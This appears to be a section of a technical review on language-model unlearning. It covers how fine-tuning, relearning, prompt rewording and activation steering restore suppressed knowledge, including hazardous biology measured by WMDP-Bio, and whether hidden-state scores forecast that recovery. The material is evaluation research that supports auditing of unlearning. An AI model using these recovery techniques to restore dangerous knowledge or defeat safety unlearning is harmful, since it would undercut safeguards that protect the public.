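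Other tests leave the weights alone and change the prompt by rewording the question, translating it or adding background. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context relearning, in which the evaluator adds related material, such as a book summary, to the prompt. The material must not contain the answer, or the test measures reading comprehension instead of recovered knowledge. Some unlearned models respond to the added material by avoiding the subject even more consistently. Prompt tests are quick, but one prompt's failure is weak evidence that the next will fail. Trying more prompts also raises the expected best score by chance alone, so results should include the number of prompts tried.

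### Reducing a recovery curve to one number

Fine-tuning produces a curve of accuracy against training steps, and a forecast needs a single value from it.

| Outcome | How to calculate it | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after a fixed budget | Test once, after a set number of steps or passes through the data | How fast the knowledge returned, and whether the curve was still rising |
| Highest accuracy on the curve | Test often and keep the maximum | When the peak came, and how much of it is luck |
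| Steps to half the original level | Count the steps until the score reaches half the original model's | How far recovery went afterwards |
| Excess over a retain-only model | Give both models the same training and subtract | The absolute level that a user would end up with |

Song and colleagues use two of these to test J-Access on TOFU. *Steps to recover* is the first step at which the average probability of the correct answers about held-out authors reaches half the original model's level. A model that doesn't reach this threshold within the budget is *censored*, meaning that the auditor knows only that it needs more steps than the budget allows. If many models are censored, the task is mostly to forecast which ones reach the threshold within the budget.

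The half-level rule doesn't work for multiple-choice accuracy. The original Zephyr scored 63.7% on WMDP-Bio, and half of that is 31.9%. The RMU version already scored 31.2% before any relearning, so a few lucky guesses would make it count as half recovered. A threshold halfway between the unlearned and original models' accuracy, here 47.5%, would avoid this.

For excess recovery, Song and colleagues call an answer *revived* if its overlap with the reference answer was less than half the original model's before relearning and at least half afterwards. Then

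$$\text{excess revival} = \text{revival rate}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{revival rate}_{\text{retain-only}}$$

where the retain-only model goes through exactly the same fine-tuning. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) makes the same subtraction for image classifiers, since general features can help even a network that never saw a class to learn it. On two small-image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, many unlearned networks were more recoverable than their retrained counterparts. On Tiny-ImageNet, more of them were no more recoverable than the reference, or less.

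Excess recovery is the better outcome to forecast when an auditor wants to know whether unlearning removed anything. A regulator worried about misuse may care more about absolute accuracy after retraining, since a model that reaches 60% on dangerous questions after an hour of training is a problem wherever the knowledge came from.

A fifth option is the area under the whole curve. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tunes on 40 of TOFU's 400 forget questions for 64 steps and rescales the average answer probability $p_t$ as

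$$y_t = \frac{p_t - p_0}{p_{\text{FT}} - p_0}$$

with $p_0$ the value before relearning and $p_{\text{FT}}$ the original model's. This is the gap-closed formula applied at every test. The tests come after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and each interval counts equally, so the first step matters as much as the last 32. The score also covers all 400 questions, including the 40 used for training. If those came back completely and nothing else did, $y_t$ would still reach about 0.1.

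### Six checkpoints fine-tuned on school mathematics

In August 2026, one author posted a course project on an online forum that shows how the gap-closed calculation works and where it goes wrong. The project took six publicly released versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all unlearned on WMDP-Bio, and fine-tuned each on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio. For the RMU version,

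$$\text{recovery} = \frac{69.5 - 28.1}{73.2 - 28.1} = \frac{41.4}{45.1} \approx 92\%$$

School mathematics contains no virology, so most of what RMU had suppressed must still have been in the weights. The other versions recovered less. ILU is an addition meant to help unlearning withstand later fine-tuning, and IDK-AP trains the model to say that it doesn't know.

| Unlearned version | WMDP-Bio before (%) | WMDP-Bio after (%) | Gap closed | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) |
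|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 92% | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 61% | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 | 54.1 | 59% | 24.9 | 54.7 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 48% | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 37% | 54.7 | 57.1 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 14% | 47.3 | 41.1 |

GradDiff appears to be about as fragile as RMU with ILU, but fine-tuning raised its MMLU score by 29.8 points as well as its WMDP-Bio score by 27.7. The GradDiff model had scored 24.9% on MMLU, about chance, so fine-tuning seems to have restored its general ability to answer exam questions, including those on biology. Some biology knowledge probably survived in the weights, because the model reached 54.1% on WMDP-Bio, well above the roughly 40% that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored without that knowledge, although those were different models. But the 59% doesn't show that fine-tuning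 reversed a targeted removal, because the model had not forgotten biology in particular. For RMU, the MMLU score fell by 3.3 points while WMDP-Bio rose by 41.4, so general repair can't explain the rise.

The denominator is also questionable, because 73.2% is the original model's accuracy before any mathematics training. If the same training had lowered the original model's accuracy by 3 percentage points, RMU's recovery would be 98%. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining both models before computing their ratio.

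This project has one author and tests one original model and one fine-tuning dataset, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact order of the methods. The recovery of accuracy after RMU is less surprising, since Łucki and colleagues had already found that unrelated fine-tuning could restore much of it.

### Correct letters without supporting reasoning

In the same project, the author raised scores without fine-tuning by removing from the activations a direction associated with unlearning. This raised the RMU model's score on WMDP-Bio from 28.0% to 53.9%. The author then had the models write out their answers, and read a small sample. Among questions that had become correct, only 40% of the RMU model's answers and 47% of those from RMU with ILU came with reasoning that supported the chosen option. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the answer, was incoherent or offered no support.

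This is less damning because unlearned models explain themselves badly even when their answers are stable. On questions that the RMU model got right both before and after the change, 63% of answers had supporting reasoning. The original model contradicted itself only about 7% of the time. A poor explanation therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, but it does make it hard to treat every newly correct answer as a recovered fact. In the extreme case of the NPO model, removing a direction closed 64% of the gap on the benchmark, yet the model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt. A smaller reading of answers from the models fine-tuned on mathematics showed a similar pattern, though the reader knew which model wrote each answer.

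Four-way probes share the multiple-choice format with the usual recovery score, so the same shortcuts and test-taking skill can raise both. If unlearning method X damages that skill more than method Y does, the probe will score lower on X, and X's multiple-choice accuracy may also return more slowly, even if both models retain the same biology knowledge. An auditor could then conclude that the probe predicts the recovery of knowledge, when it had predicted only the return of test-taking skill.

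One remedy is to measure recovery in a second format, such as short written answers marked against a key, and check whether the probe predicts that too. Another is to score both the probe and the relearned model on O'Brien and colleagues' robust subset of WMDP-Bio. Neither fully solves the problem, but if the probe still predicts recovery in both tests, its predictions are unlikely to reflect format alone.

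### Why unlearning methods change places

A probe's predictions can be tested only on models that differ in how much they recover. If every ratio is above 88%, as in Deeb and Roger's experiments, there is little variation to predict. Later methods provide more. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), relearning two of five forgotten topics recovered only 3 of 60 answers on the other three topics after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Even here, measured recovery depends on the relearning budget, since it tripled between 200 and 1,000 steps.

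Unequal numbers of training steps can also produce a false ranking of relearning datasets. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) re-examined BLUR's finding that relearning on closely related text recovers more knowledge. BLUR had trained for one pass through each dataset, so larger datasets received more updates. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and kept the best score reached during training, the advantage of related text largely disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even "Lorem ipsum" did about as well as related text.

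They argue that the form of the relearning sentences matters more than their subject. On TOFU, they unlearned ten authors and tested whether the model would again give an author's full name. One relearning set asked other questions about the same authors, such as their birthplace, and the other asked for the full names of different authors. The second set consistently recovered more, even though the first contained the names being tested. With gradient ascent stopped after 50 unlearning steps, the questions about the same authors recovered nothing, while the name questions brought the names back within a few updates. The choice of relearning data also affects how unlearning methods compare. SCRUB suppressed the names earlier than gradient ascent and NPO did, so it looked best before relearning, but the name questions restored them completely.

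*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that relearning tends to need fewer examples when the relearning data have the same format as the unlearning data. A method will therefore look weaker if the evaluator's relearning data happen to share the format of its unlearning data.

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, show how much recovery can depend on which facts the attacker holds. Their method divides the forget set into three parts, A, B and C. It unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. They applied it to RMU and to SimNPO, a variant of NPO, on Zephyr-7B, then retrained on one part and tested on another. The figures below are the best accuracy across epochs.

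| Accuracy on WMDP (%) | Retrain on A, test on C (multiple choice) | Retrain on C, test on A (multiple choice) | Retrain on C, test on B (multiple choice) | Retrain on C, test on B (raw text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 45 | 43 | 39 | 44 |
| Layered RMU | 50 | 26 | 34 | 42 |
| SimNPO | 50 | 52 | 48 | 44 |
| Layered SimNPO | 41 | 42 | 45 | 42 |

Layered RMU is close to chance when the attacker holds C and wants A, but ties for worst when the attacker holds A and wants C. The last two columns differ only in the format of the retraining data. The four methods are up to 14 points apart with multiple-choice data, but within 2 points of each other with raw text. A probe score taken before relearning is the same in all four columns, so it can't predict them all equally well.

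Damage to the model distorts the ranking even when the test stays the same. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu et al., 2026) uses Retraining on T to compare RMU with MLP Breaking on Llama-3.1-8B. MLP Breaking trains the MLPs' outputs on forget text to be orthogonal to the original outputs. The original model scored 64.0% on WMDP-Bio, 68.4% on the dates of historical events and 65.1% on MMLU.

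| Method and forget set | Before relearning (%) | After (%) | Gap closed | MMLU after unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, WMDP-Bio | 26.7 | 49.8 | 62% | 45.5 |
| MLP Breaking, WMDP-Bio | 29.9 | 58.8 | 85% | 58.7 |
| RMU, historical dates | 33.0 | 64.3 | 88% | 56.8 |
| MLP Breaking, historical dates | 27.0 | 51.5 | 59% | 60.8 |

RMU resists relearning better on biology and worse on dates. Its better result on biology came with a loss of almost 20 points on MMLU, so the model may have recovered less partly because its general abilities were damaged. When MLP Breaking was combined with two techniques that steer unlearning away from directions shared by many texts, relearning raised biology accuracy only from 22.8% to 26.4%, with MMLU at 64.5%. This result is much better evidence of robustness, because general damage can't explain the low recovery.

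A good MMLU score doesn't rule out damage to knowledge close to the forgotten topic. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, before and after unlearning Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP. With RMU, perplexity was unchanged on general Wikipedia text but about a hundred times higher on text that the model was supposed to retain from the same fields. Relearning might repair some of this damage, and a gain on the forgotten questions could come from that repair. The closest available check is to test the model on harmless questions from the same field before and after relearning, alongside MMLU.

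## How well hidden-state scores forecast recovery

To show that a hidden-state score forecasts recovery, researchers have to score many unlearned models, relearn each one and check whether models with higher scores recover more. Song and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind. Their score, J-Access, predicted fairly well how quickly whole models recovered, but not which facts came back. J-Access isn't a trained probe, and no published study seems to have run the same test on trained linear probes.

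### What a fair test requires

Suppose an auditor has one hidden-state score and one recovery figure for each of $n$ unlearned models. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the models on the two lists. Without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. It is $+1$ if the orders match, $-1$ if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. Ranks are safer than raw values here because nobody knows what shape the relation between probe accuracy and recovery should have.

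The auditor has to choose the layer, the token and the expected direction before relearning, because picking the best layer afterwards can produce a high correlation by chance. With 11 models and no real relation, the best of 32 independent layers would typically show a correlation of 0.65 to 0.7, positive or negative. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the 5% level with 80% probability takes about 29 models, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 85. With six models, as in the school mathematics project, the true correlation would have to be about 0.89 for the same probability of detection.

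Recovery varies with the training seed. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* repeated SimNPO unlearning with three seeds, and the area under the recovery curve was 0.310, 0.352 and 0.324. No predictor can be expected to rank models that differ by less than this spread. The choice of scorer for written answers seems to matter less, because Yoon and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between keyword matching, text similarity and an AI judge.

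A hidden-state score should also add something to the output score. A model that still answers correctly fairly often will probably have informative hidden states and recover quickly, so the two scores may carry the same forecast. With $s$ the hidden-state score, $o$ the output score and $y$ the recovery, the partial correlation removes the overlap:

$$\rho_{sy\cdot o} = \frac{\rho_{sy}-\rho_{so}\,\rho_{oy}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{so}^2)(1-\rho_{oy}^2)}}$$

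If $\rho_{sy}=0.5$, $\rho_{so}=0.8$ and $\rho_{oy}=0.6$, the partial correlation between the hidden-state score and recovery, controlling for the outputs, is $0.02/0.48\approx 0.04$. Almost all of the score's apparent predictive value would then come from information already available in the outputs.

Differences between unlearning methods can also create a correlation. If refusal-trained models have high probe scores and recover quickly, while NPO models have low scores and recover slowly, the pooled correlation will be high even if the probe can't tell which of two NPO models is more fragile. The method's name would have been just as good a predictor. The remedy is to compute $\rho_m$ separately for each method $m$, with $n_m$ models, and pool the results:

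$$\bar\rho = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\sum_m (n_m-3)\,\operatorname{artanh}\rho_m}{\sum_m (n_m-3)}\right)$$

A short relearning run is the obvious low-compute alternative to a probe. The run in the SimNPO experiment took 64 steps with four examples each, so it processed 256 examples forwards and backwards. A probe on WMDP-Bio needs 1,273 forward passes before any fitting. The short run doesn't clearly take more compute, and it measures fragility directly. It should use different data from the final test, because otherwise it only measures the beginning of the recovery curve it is meant to forecast. A probe has one practical advantage, which is that it doesn't produce a model with some of its dangerous knowledge restored.

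### How J-Access works

J-Access uses the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates the words that a hidden state pushes the model towards. Unlike the logit lens, which applies the output matrix $W$ directly to the hidden state $h_\ell$, it takes the remaining layers into account, using the derivative of the final hidden state $h_L$ with respect to $h_\ell$:

$$J_\ell = \frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell} = \prod_{j=L}^{\ell+1}\left(I+\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial h_{j-1}}\right)$$

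Each layer adds $f_j$ to its input, so each contributes a factor of the identity matrix $I$ plus its own derivative. Since $J_\ell$ changes from prompt to prompt, the lens uses an average $\bar J_\ell$:

$$\text{logit lens: } W h_\ell \qquad\qquad \text{Jacobian lens: } W \bar J_\ell h_\ell$$

The logit lens is the special case $\bar J_\ell = I$. Both give one score for every token in the vocabulary.

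Song and colleagues then look for the forgotten concept among those scores. For one of TOFU's invented authors, the concept tokens might include the words "historical fiction". Let $C_i$ be the concept tokens for item $i$ and $B$ a band of layers. The item's score is the best rank that any of its tokens reaches in the band. In outline, the model's score is the share of the $N$ items whose best rank falls within some cutoff $k$:

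$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\min_{\ell\in B,\;c\in C_i}\operatorname{rank}_\ell(c)\le k\right]$$

The last step rescales $A$ so that the retain-only model scores 0 and the original model scores 1, as in the normalised score for probes.

J-Access is a fixed readout that takes the matrix $\bar J_\ell$ from the model's own derivatives and never fits a classifier to labelled answers. Unlike a trained probe, it therefore can't learn shortcuts from training labels. But it misses information that the later layers ignore, which a trained probe might find.

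### The audit of 398 models

Song and colleagues audited 398 public models released with *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a library for comparing unlearning methods. The models were made with eight such methods on TOFU. In 85% of them, the forgotten concepts were more accessible than in the retain-only model. The median normalised score was 0.69, so the typical model had closed less than a third of the gap between the original and the retain-only model.

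Several controls support interpreting the signal as leftover knowledge. It was absent for matched invented people the models had never seen, it exceeded the score of decoy tokens, and it barely changed when Song and colleagues refitted the lens on the unlearned models. It also agreed with an independent patching measure, the Unlearning Depth Score (rank correlation −0.72).

Models with similar output scores had very different J-Access scores, even within the same method. The settings below show how much results can vary within each of two methods. "Revival" is the share of held-out answers that models recovered after relearning.

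| Unlearned model | J-Access | Revival |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, deep setting | 0.05 | 0.000 |
| GradDiff, deep setting | 0.09 | 0.025 |
| Refusal-style DPO | 0.15 | 0.020 |
| RMU, shallow setting | 0.59 | 0.695 |
| GradDiff, shallow setting | 0.62 | 0.800 |

The almost perfect agreement overstates how well J-Access forecasts recovery. "Deep" and "shallow" refer to the patching measure, so these RMU and GradDiff models come from opposite ends of its range. The table is better evidence that a method's name is a poor guide to recovery. A regulator told only that a developer used RMU would not know whether to expect a revival rate of zero or 70%.

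### Forecasts for whole models

To test forecasting, Song and colleagues compared each model's J-Access before relearning with its excess revival and its steps to recover. The right-hand column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that J-Access ranks two randomly chosen models correctly, assuming roughly bell-shaped data.

| Analysis | Rank correlation | Correct order for a pair of models |
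|---|---|---|
| All attacked models, excess revival | +0.35 | 62% |
| Controlling for forget quality and general ability | +0.33 | 61% |
| Within methods, pooled | +0.45 | 65% |
| Within methods, wider set of concept tokens | +0.71 | 76% |
| Only models that pass the output test | +0.18 | 56% |
| Steps to recover | −0.70 | 75% |

The sign in the last row is negative because models with more access need fewer steps.

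The within-method result is the most convincing. The correlation was positive for all eight methods, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening if the methods were independent and there were no relation. The within-method correlation is also higher than the pooled one, so J-Access does more than identify weak methods. Controlling for forget quality and general ability lowered the correlation only from +0.35 to +0.33, so they account for very little of the link.

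The −0.70 correlation is harder to interpret because a lightly unlearned model starts closer to the recovery threshold, which is half the original model's answer probability. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect how much probability was left in the outputs. The controls for forget quality and general ability applied to excess revival, so they don't rule this out. The +0.71 comes from a variant of the score with an extended token set. A forecast that depends this much on the choice of tokens should be repeated on new models before anyone relies on it.

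The +0.18 row is probably the most relevant to a release decision because it covers only models with a forget quality above 0.01, which are the ones that appear to have forgotten. An auditor doesn't need hidden states to reject a model that still recites the answers. Among the models in this row, J-Access orders a pair correctly 56% of the time, barely better than chance, and a correlation of 0.18 is statistically significant only with about 120 models or more. Restricting the pool to similar models lowers almost any correlation, so J-Access may still contain the same information about these models, but it is less useful for choosing among them.

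The 398 models are also not independent experiments, because many use the same method with different settings and share any peculiarities of the original model, the invented authors and the training code. One check would be to fit the relation between score and recovery on seven methods and test it on the eighth, though this would not show whether the relation holds for knowledge learned in pretraining.

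Output scores do worse than hidden-state scores on a related test, which measures how far relearning moves a metric on the unlearned model compared with the retain-only model. A value near 1 means that relearning reveals little that the metric had missed. *OpenUnlearning* reports 0.48 for ROUGE, which measures the overlap between a model's text and a reference answer. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), variants of ROUGE score only 0.06 to 0.20, because unlearned models regained their answers far faster than the retain-only model learned them. The logit lens scores 0.812, which suggests that hidden states contain much of what relearning later brings out. However, a metric can be stable under relearning without predicting recovery, as it would be if it gave every model the same number.

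### Why the forecast fails for single facts

Song and colleagues also tested whether J-Access could predict which forgotten items would recover within a single model. They measured this with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, and report the median across models.

| Predictor, measured before relearning | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.582 |
| Best of six membership-inference tests | 0.579 |
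| J-Access, wider concept set | 0.555 |
| Logit lens | 0.548 |
| J-Access, direction fixed in advance | 0.504 |

Membership-inference tests estimate whether a text was in a model's training data. Adding J-Access to a combination of these tests and the answer probability improved the AUROC by 0.0002.

The difference between 0.555 and 0.504 may be an artefact of using the data to decide whether a high or a low score predicts revival, which makes every AUROC at least 0.5. If 20 of a model's 200 items revived, a useless predictor would have a median AUROC of about 0.55 when the auditor chose the direction separately for each model. The 0.504 figure, which has the direction fixed in advance, is more trustworthy and is at chance level.

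A score can forecast for models and fail for items without any contradiction. Write the score of item $i$ in model $m$ as

$$a_{mi} = A_m + e_{mi}$$

where $A_m$ is the model's overall level of access and $e_{mi}$ is the item's deviation from it. If recovery depends on $A_m$ but not on $e_{mi}$, a comparison of models succeeds and a comparison of items within one model fails. It would be wrong to look at the model-level result and conclude that the items with the highest scores are the ones at risk.

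Song and colleagues explain this with a *shared retrieval pathway*. They propose that fine-tuning disables a common route by which the model retrieves many facts, but leaves the facts intact. Relearning facts about a few authors reopens the route for the others. On this account, J-Access measures how far unlearning has displaced the route, which is a property of the whole model.

There is good evidence that some unlearning works this way. Retraining on some of the birthdays that Deeb and Roger had deliberately hidden brought back nearly all the others. Hu, Fu and colleagues found in *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned LLMs via Benign Relearning* that relearning on public medical articles could lead an unlearned model to output harmful knowledge about bioweapons. General articles seem unlikely to repair many hidden facts one at a time.

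But the shallow models in the table above recovered 70–80% of their answers, whereas a pathway that is simply open or closed would bring back nearly all or nearly none. The pathway might reopen only partly, in which case the facts the model was closest to answering correctly should return first. The probability of the correct answer should identify those facts, but it predicted recovery with an AUROC of only 0.582. So the account needs something more to explain which facts return.

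The predictors may fail on individual facts because of chance during relearning. If the order of the training batches determines which facts cross the revival threshold, no score taken beforehand could predict them. Relearning copies of the same unlearned model with different seeds and comparing the lists of revived facts would test this. If the lists mostly agree, the facts differ in some stable way that all five predictors miss. Otherwise, the item-level failure is not evidence about the quality of J-Access.

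Recovery may also depend on the form of the questions. Yoon and colleagues restored a model's knowledge of forgotten authors' names by training it on name questions about other authors. If this result generalizes, an item's recovery depends on whether the relearning data contain questions of the same form, and a predictor that uses only the concept's rank in the hidden states would miss this. The result could still be compatible with a shared pathway if each kind of question has its own. Comparing recovery by question type would test this with very little extra work.

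The simplest explanation is that items within a model may barely differ in access. If unlearning lowers every author's rank by about the same amount, there is little difference between items left to predict. An auditor could check this by comparing the spread of scores within models to the spread between them.

### Other internal scores, other attacks

J-Access has been up against fine-tuning only. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, tested a different kind of score against four attacks, none of which retrains the model. They take a question $q_i$ about a concept such as Harry Potter, write $K$ versions $a_i^{(k)}$ with the identity removed, and subtract the average hidden state:

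$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} h\big(a_i^{(k)}\big)$$

The differences should point in roughly the same direction if the model knows the concept and scatter if it doesn't. One way to measure scatter is to split the questions into ten batches, average the differences in each, and take the mean squared distance between the ten resulting directions. Another is to compute an entropy, which is 0 when all the differences lie along one line and grows as they spread over more dimensions.

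Peleg and colleagues unlearned three concepts from three models with five methods and correlated scatter with attack success over 44 or 45 runs.

| Attack | Measure of scatter | Correlation with attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Related material in the prompt | Distance between batch directions | −0.51 |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | Entropy of the raw hidden states | +0.45 |
| Steering the hidden states | Entropy of the difference vectors | +0.48 |
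| Membership inference | None of nine measures | Not significant |

Recovery decreases with scatter in the first row and increases with it in the next two. Peleg and colleagues suggest that in-context recovery needs one coherent direction, while optimised text and steering can use many. They say they have not checked this explanation against the models' answers.

Their other analyses make me doubt it.

 

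On a smaller set of 11 runs, the entropy of the normalised difference vectors at layer 30 has a correlation of −0.83 with the success of optimised text, compared with +0.45 in the table. For steering, the best batch-direction measure has a correlation of −0.45 with success over all 54 configurations, compared with +0.48 for the entropy. An auditor could therefore forecast either more or less recovery from the same attack, depending on the measure, the layer and the set of runs.

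The strongest results come from the smallest samples. Peleg and colleagues report correlations of −0.85 for optimised text (11 runs) and −0.89 for in-context recovery (15 runs) at the best of about 30 layers. Both remain significant after their correction for multiple tests, but choosing the best layer would produce fairly strong correlations on 11 runs even if the scores were unrelated to recovery.

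Ataee and Triantafillou tried a score based on the weights. Write $g_i(x,w)$ for the gradient of the loss on text $x$ with respect to the $i$-th weight of a model with weights $w$. The average of its square over $n$ texts measures how sensitive the loss is to that weight. The score then compares the model before ($w$) and after ($w'$) unlearning:

$$s_i(w) = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_i(x_k,w)^2, \qquad \text{change} = \frac{\lVert s(w)-s(w')\rVert}{\lVert s(w)\rVert}$$

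Across 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B unlearned on WMDP, the change on the forget set correlated with the accuracy regained in relearning at 0.65 ($p=0.030$), so the models that unlearning had changed most tended to recover most. Recovery was measured in points regained, not as the share of the gap closed, so models that had lost little accuracy had little to regain. Three methods had hardly changed the model, and their recovery was between −0.2 and +0.6 points. These three probably account for much of the correlation. Among methods that did remove accuracy, RMU had a larger change than its variant Adaptive RMU (7.05% against 6.43%) but regained fewer points (27.4 against 30.2).

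The score was more useful for spotting collapse. Gradient ascent, GradDiff and a third method changed the model's sensitivity on ordinary Wikipedia text by 11–15%, and relearning recovered at most 1.2 points. An auditor who saw only the low recovery might have mistaken these collapsed models for the most secure ones.

### Eight methods under changed prompts

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* compares eight unlearning methods on WMDP-Bio and also trains probes, so it comes close to testing probes against a second kind of recovery. The researchers reworded the questions, translated them, replaced technical terms, or added unrelated filler text before the questions. They took the most probable answer letter as the model's choice.

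| Unlearned model | Original questions (%) | Best changed prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 30.7 | 34.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 30.2 | 55.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 27.7 | 28.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ELM | 33.0 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR | 27.8 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PB&J | 32.3 | 35.2 |

Only ELM proved vulnerable, to one kind of filler text. On Zephyr, that text restored about 70% of the accuracy that unlearning had removed (the original model scored 66.5%). RMU gained 3.5 points on Zephyr, only slightly more than the best of 18 prompts would gain by chance. Representation rerouting, PB&J (a projection-based method), TAR (which trains a model to resist later tampering), GradDiff, RepNoise and RMU with adversarial training also resisted. The last four lost general ability, which may explain part of their resistance.

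The study reports layer-by-layer probe results only for the original Zephyr and its RMU and ELM versions, so readers cannot check whether probes and prompts agree across all eight methods. For RMU and ELM, agreement depends on which prompt the probe sees. With the filler text, the probes found the answers in ELM but not in RMU, matching the models' own accuracy. But both measurements used the same prompt at the same time, so their agreement does not test forecasting. Gandikota and colleagues had earlier found low probe scores for both methods on the ordinary questions, and those scores did not predict that the filler text would recover answers from ELM but not from RMU.

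Fine-tuning may reverse the ranking of ELM and RMU. ELM closed 36% of its gap on biology after relearning on the forget set, while RMU closed 92% after training on school mathematics, even though its probes performed at chance. The comparison is rough because the original models and the training data differed. But if RMU resists prompts and is vulnerable to fine-tuning, while ELM is closer to the opposite, no single score can rank them correctly for both attacks, so a forecast has to specify which attack it covers.

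### What is known about trained probes

No published study appears to correlate the scores of ordinary trained linear probes, layer by layer, with relearning across many unlearned models. J-Access comes closest, but its results may not apply to trained probes. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained probes on models that each hold a hidden concept. In some conditions the probes identified the concept almost perfectly while the logit lens did not rank its token highly. A trained probe can find information that is far from the output. If distance from the output determines relearning speed, as Song and colleagues think, a probe might forecast worse than J-Access, because it would give high scores to both near and distant knowledge.

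In the closest case with a trained probe, Rupa and Andy edited a small model so that it no longer produced a memorised secret. They then counted how many steps of training on the secret itself it took to raise its probability above 0.90.

| Part of the model edited | Steps until the secret returns |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Value matrix | 1 |
| Feedforward block | 3 |
| Value matrix and feedforward block | 3 |
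| Embedding | 2 |

The probe scored a perfect 1.000 on the model with the edited value matrix, and the secret returned after one training step, which fits the idea that decodable knowledge returns quickly. But during 50 steps of training that didn't include the secret, the secret's probability never passed 0.0026. The same probe score therefore went with immediate recovery under one kind of training and none under another. A one-step difference between edits is also too coarse to support a ranking, and these results come from one secret in one test model.

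Evidence from outside unlearning supports a causal link between leftover representations and fast relearning. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on one language and then switched them to another. When retrained on the first language, these models reached 70% accuracy at predicting the next token in fewer steps than models that had never been trained on it. When the researchers swapped layers between the two kinds of model, replacing the earliest layers reduced this advantage most. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation because it identifies the layers that the advantage depends on. But the models lost the language through ordinary further training, and unlearning methods may leave different traces.

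*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a similar split in language models. Performance came back rapidly when unlearning left the geometry of the hidden states largely intact, but recovery was difficult or impossible when the geometry had drifted substantially. Output scores looked much the same in both cases. This suggests that probes would separate the extremes, roughly as Guo and colleagues found with the athletes, but it is little help in predicting recovery for the models in between.

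*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* suggests how to build the missing test of whether probe scores forecast recovery. In its experiments on an artificial grammar, fine-tuned models soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but their hidden states kept representing those rules for orders of magnitude more steps. The time to suppress the outputs grew as $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the time to lose the representations grew as $1/\eta^2$. An auditor could therefore save many copies of a model during one long unlearning run, after its output score has flattened. These copies would have similar output scores but differ in how much a probe can decode, which is the variation needed to test the probe's forecast. The test would still need runs with several methods and seeds, because copies from a single run are not independent.

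## Why knowledge can return after a probe at chance

Łucki and colleagues measured both a hidden-state score and later recovery on the same three unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B, so the two can be compared. For the hidden-state score, they applied the logit lens after every layer, took the highest-scoring of the four answer letters, and reported the accuracy at the best layer. Separately, they fine-tuned each model on five multiple-choice questions written from forget-set documents and retested it on WMDP-Bio. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4%.

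| Zephyr-7B | Before (%) | Logit lens, best layer (%) | After fine-tuning on five questions (%) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 31.8 | 62.4 | 94% |
| NPO | 29.5 | 38.6 | 47.4 | 51% |
| DPO refusal training | 27.9 | 48.2 | 57.3 | 81% |

For RMU, the fraction of the gap closed is $(62.4-29.9)/(64.4-29.9) = 32.5/34.5 \approx 94\%$. The model can't have learned the roughly 414 extra answers behind those 32.5 points from five questions. Ten questions from the retain set produced the same ranking of methods, with 61.6% for RMU, 57.0% for DPO and 52.7% for NPO. A general improvement in ability can't explain the RMU result either, because the RMU model's MMLU score rose by less than a point.

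RMU has the lowest lens score and the highest recovery. NPO is second on the lens and last on recovery, and DPO is first on the lens and second on recovery, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(2^2+1^2+1^2)}{3\,(3^2-1)} = -0.5$$

The study's text gives DPO's lens score as 56%, not 48.2%, but DPO ranks first either way. On the cybersecurity questions the correlation is also −0.5, with 94% of the gap closed for RMU, 74% for NPO and 71% for DPO. Those gaps are only 9 to 15 points wide, so the order of NPO and DPO could easily be noise.

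The negative sign is weak evidence, because three of the six possible orderings of three models give a correlation of −0.5 or −1. An uninformative score would therefore do this badly half the time. There is also only one model per method, and the logit lens is a fixed readout that can miss information a trained probe would find.

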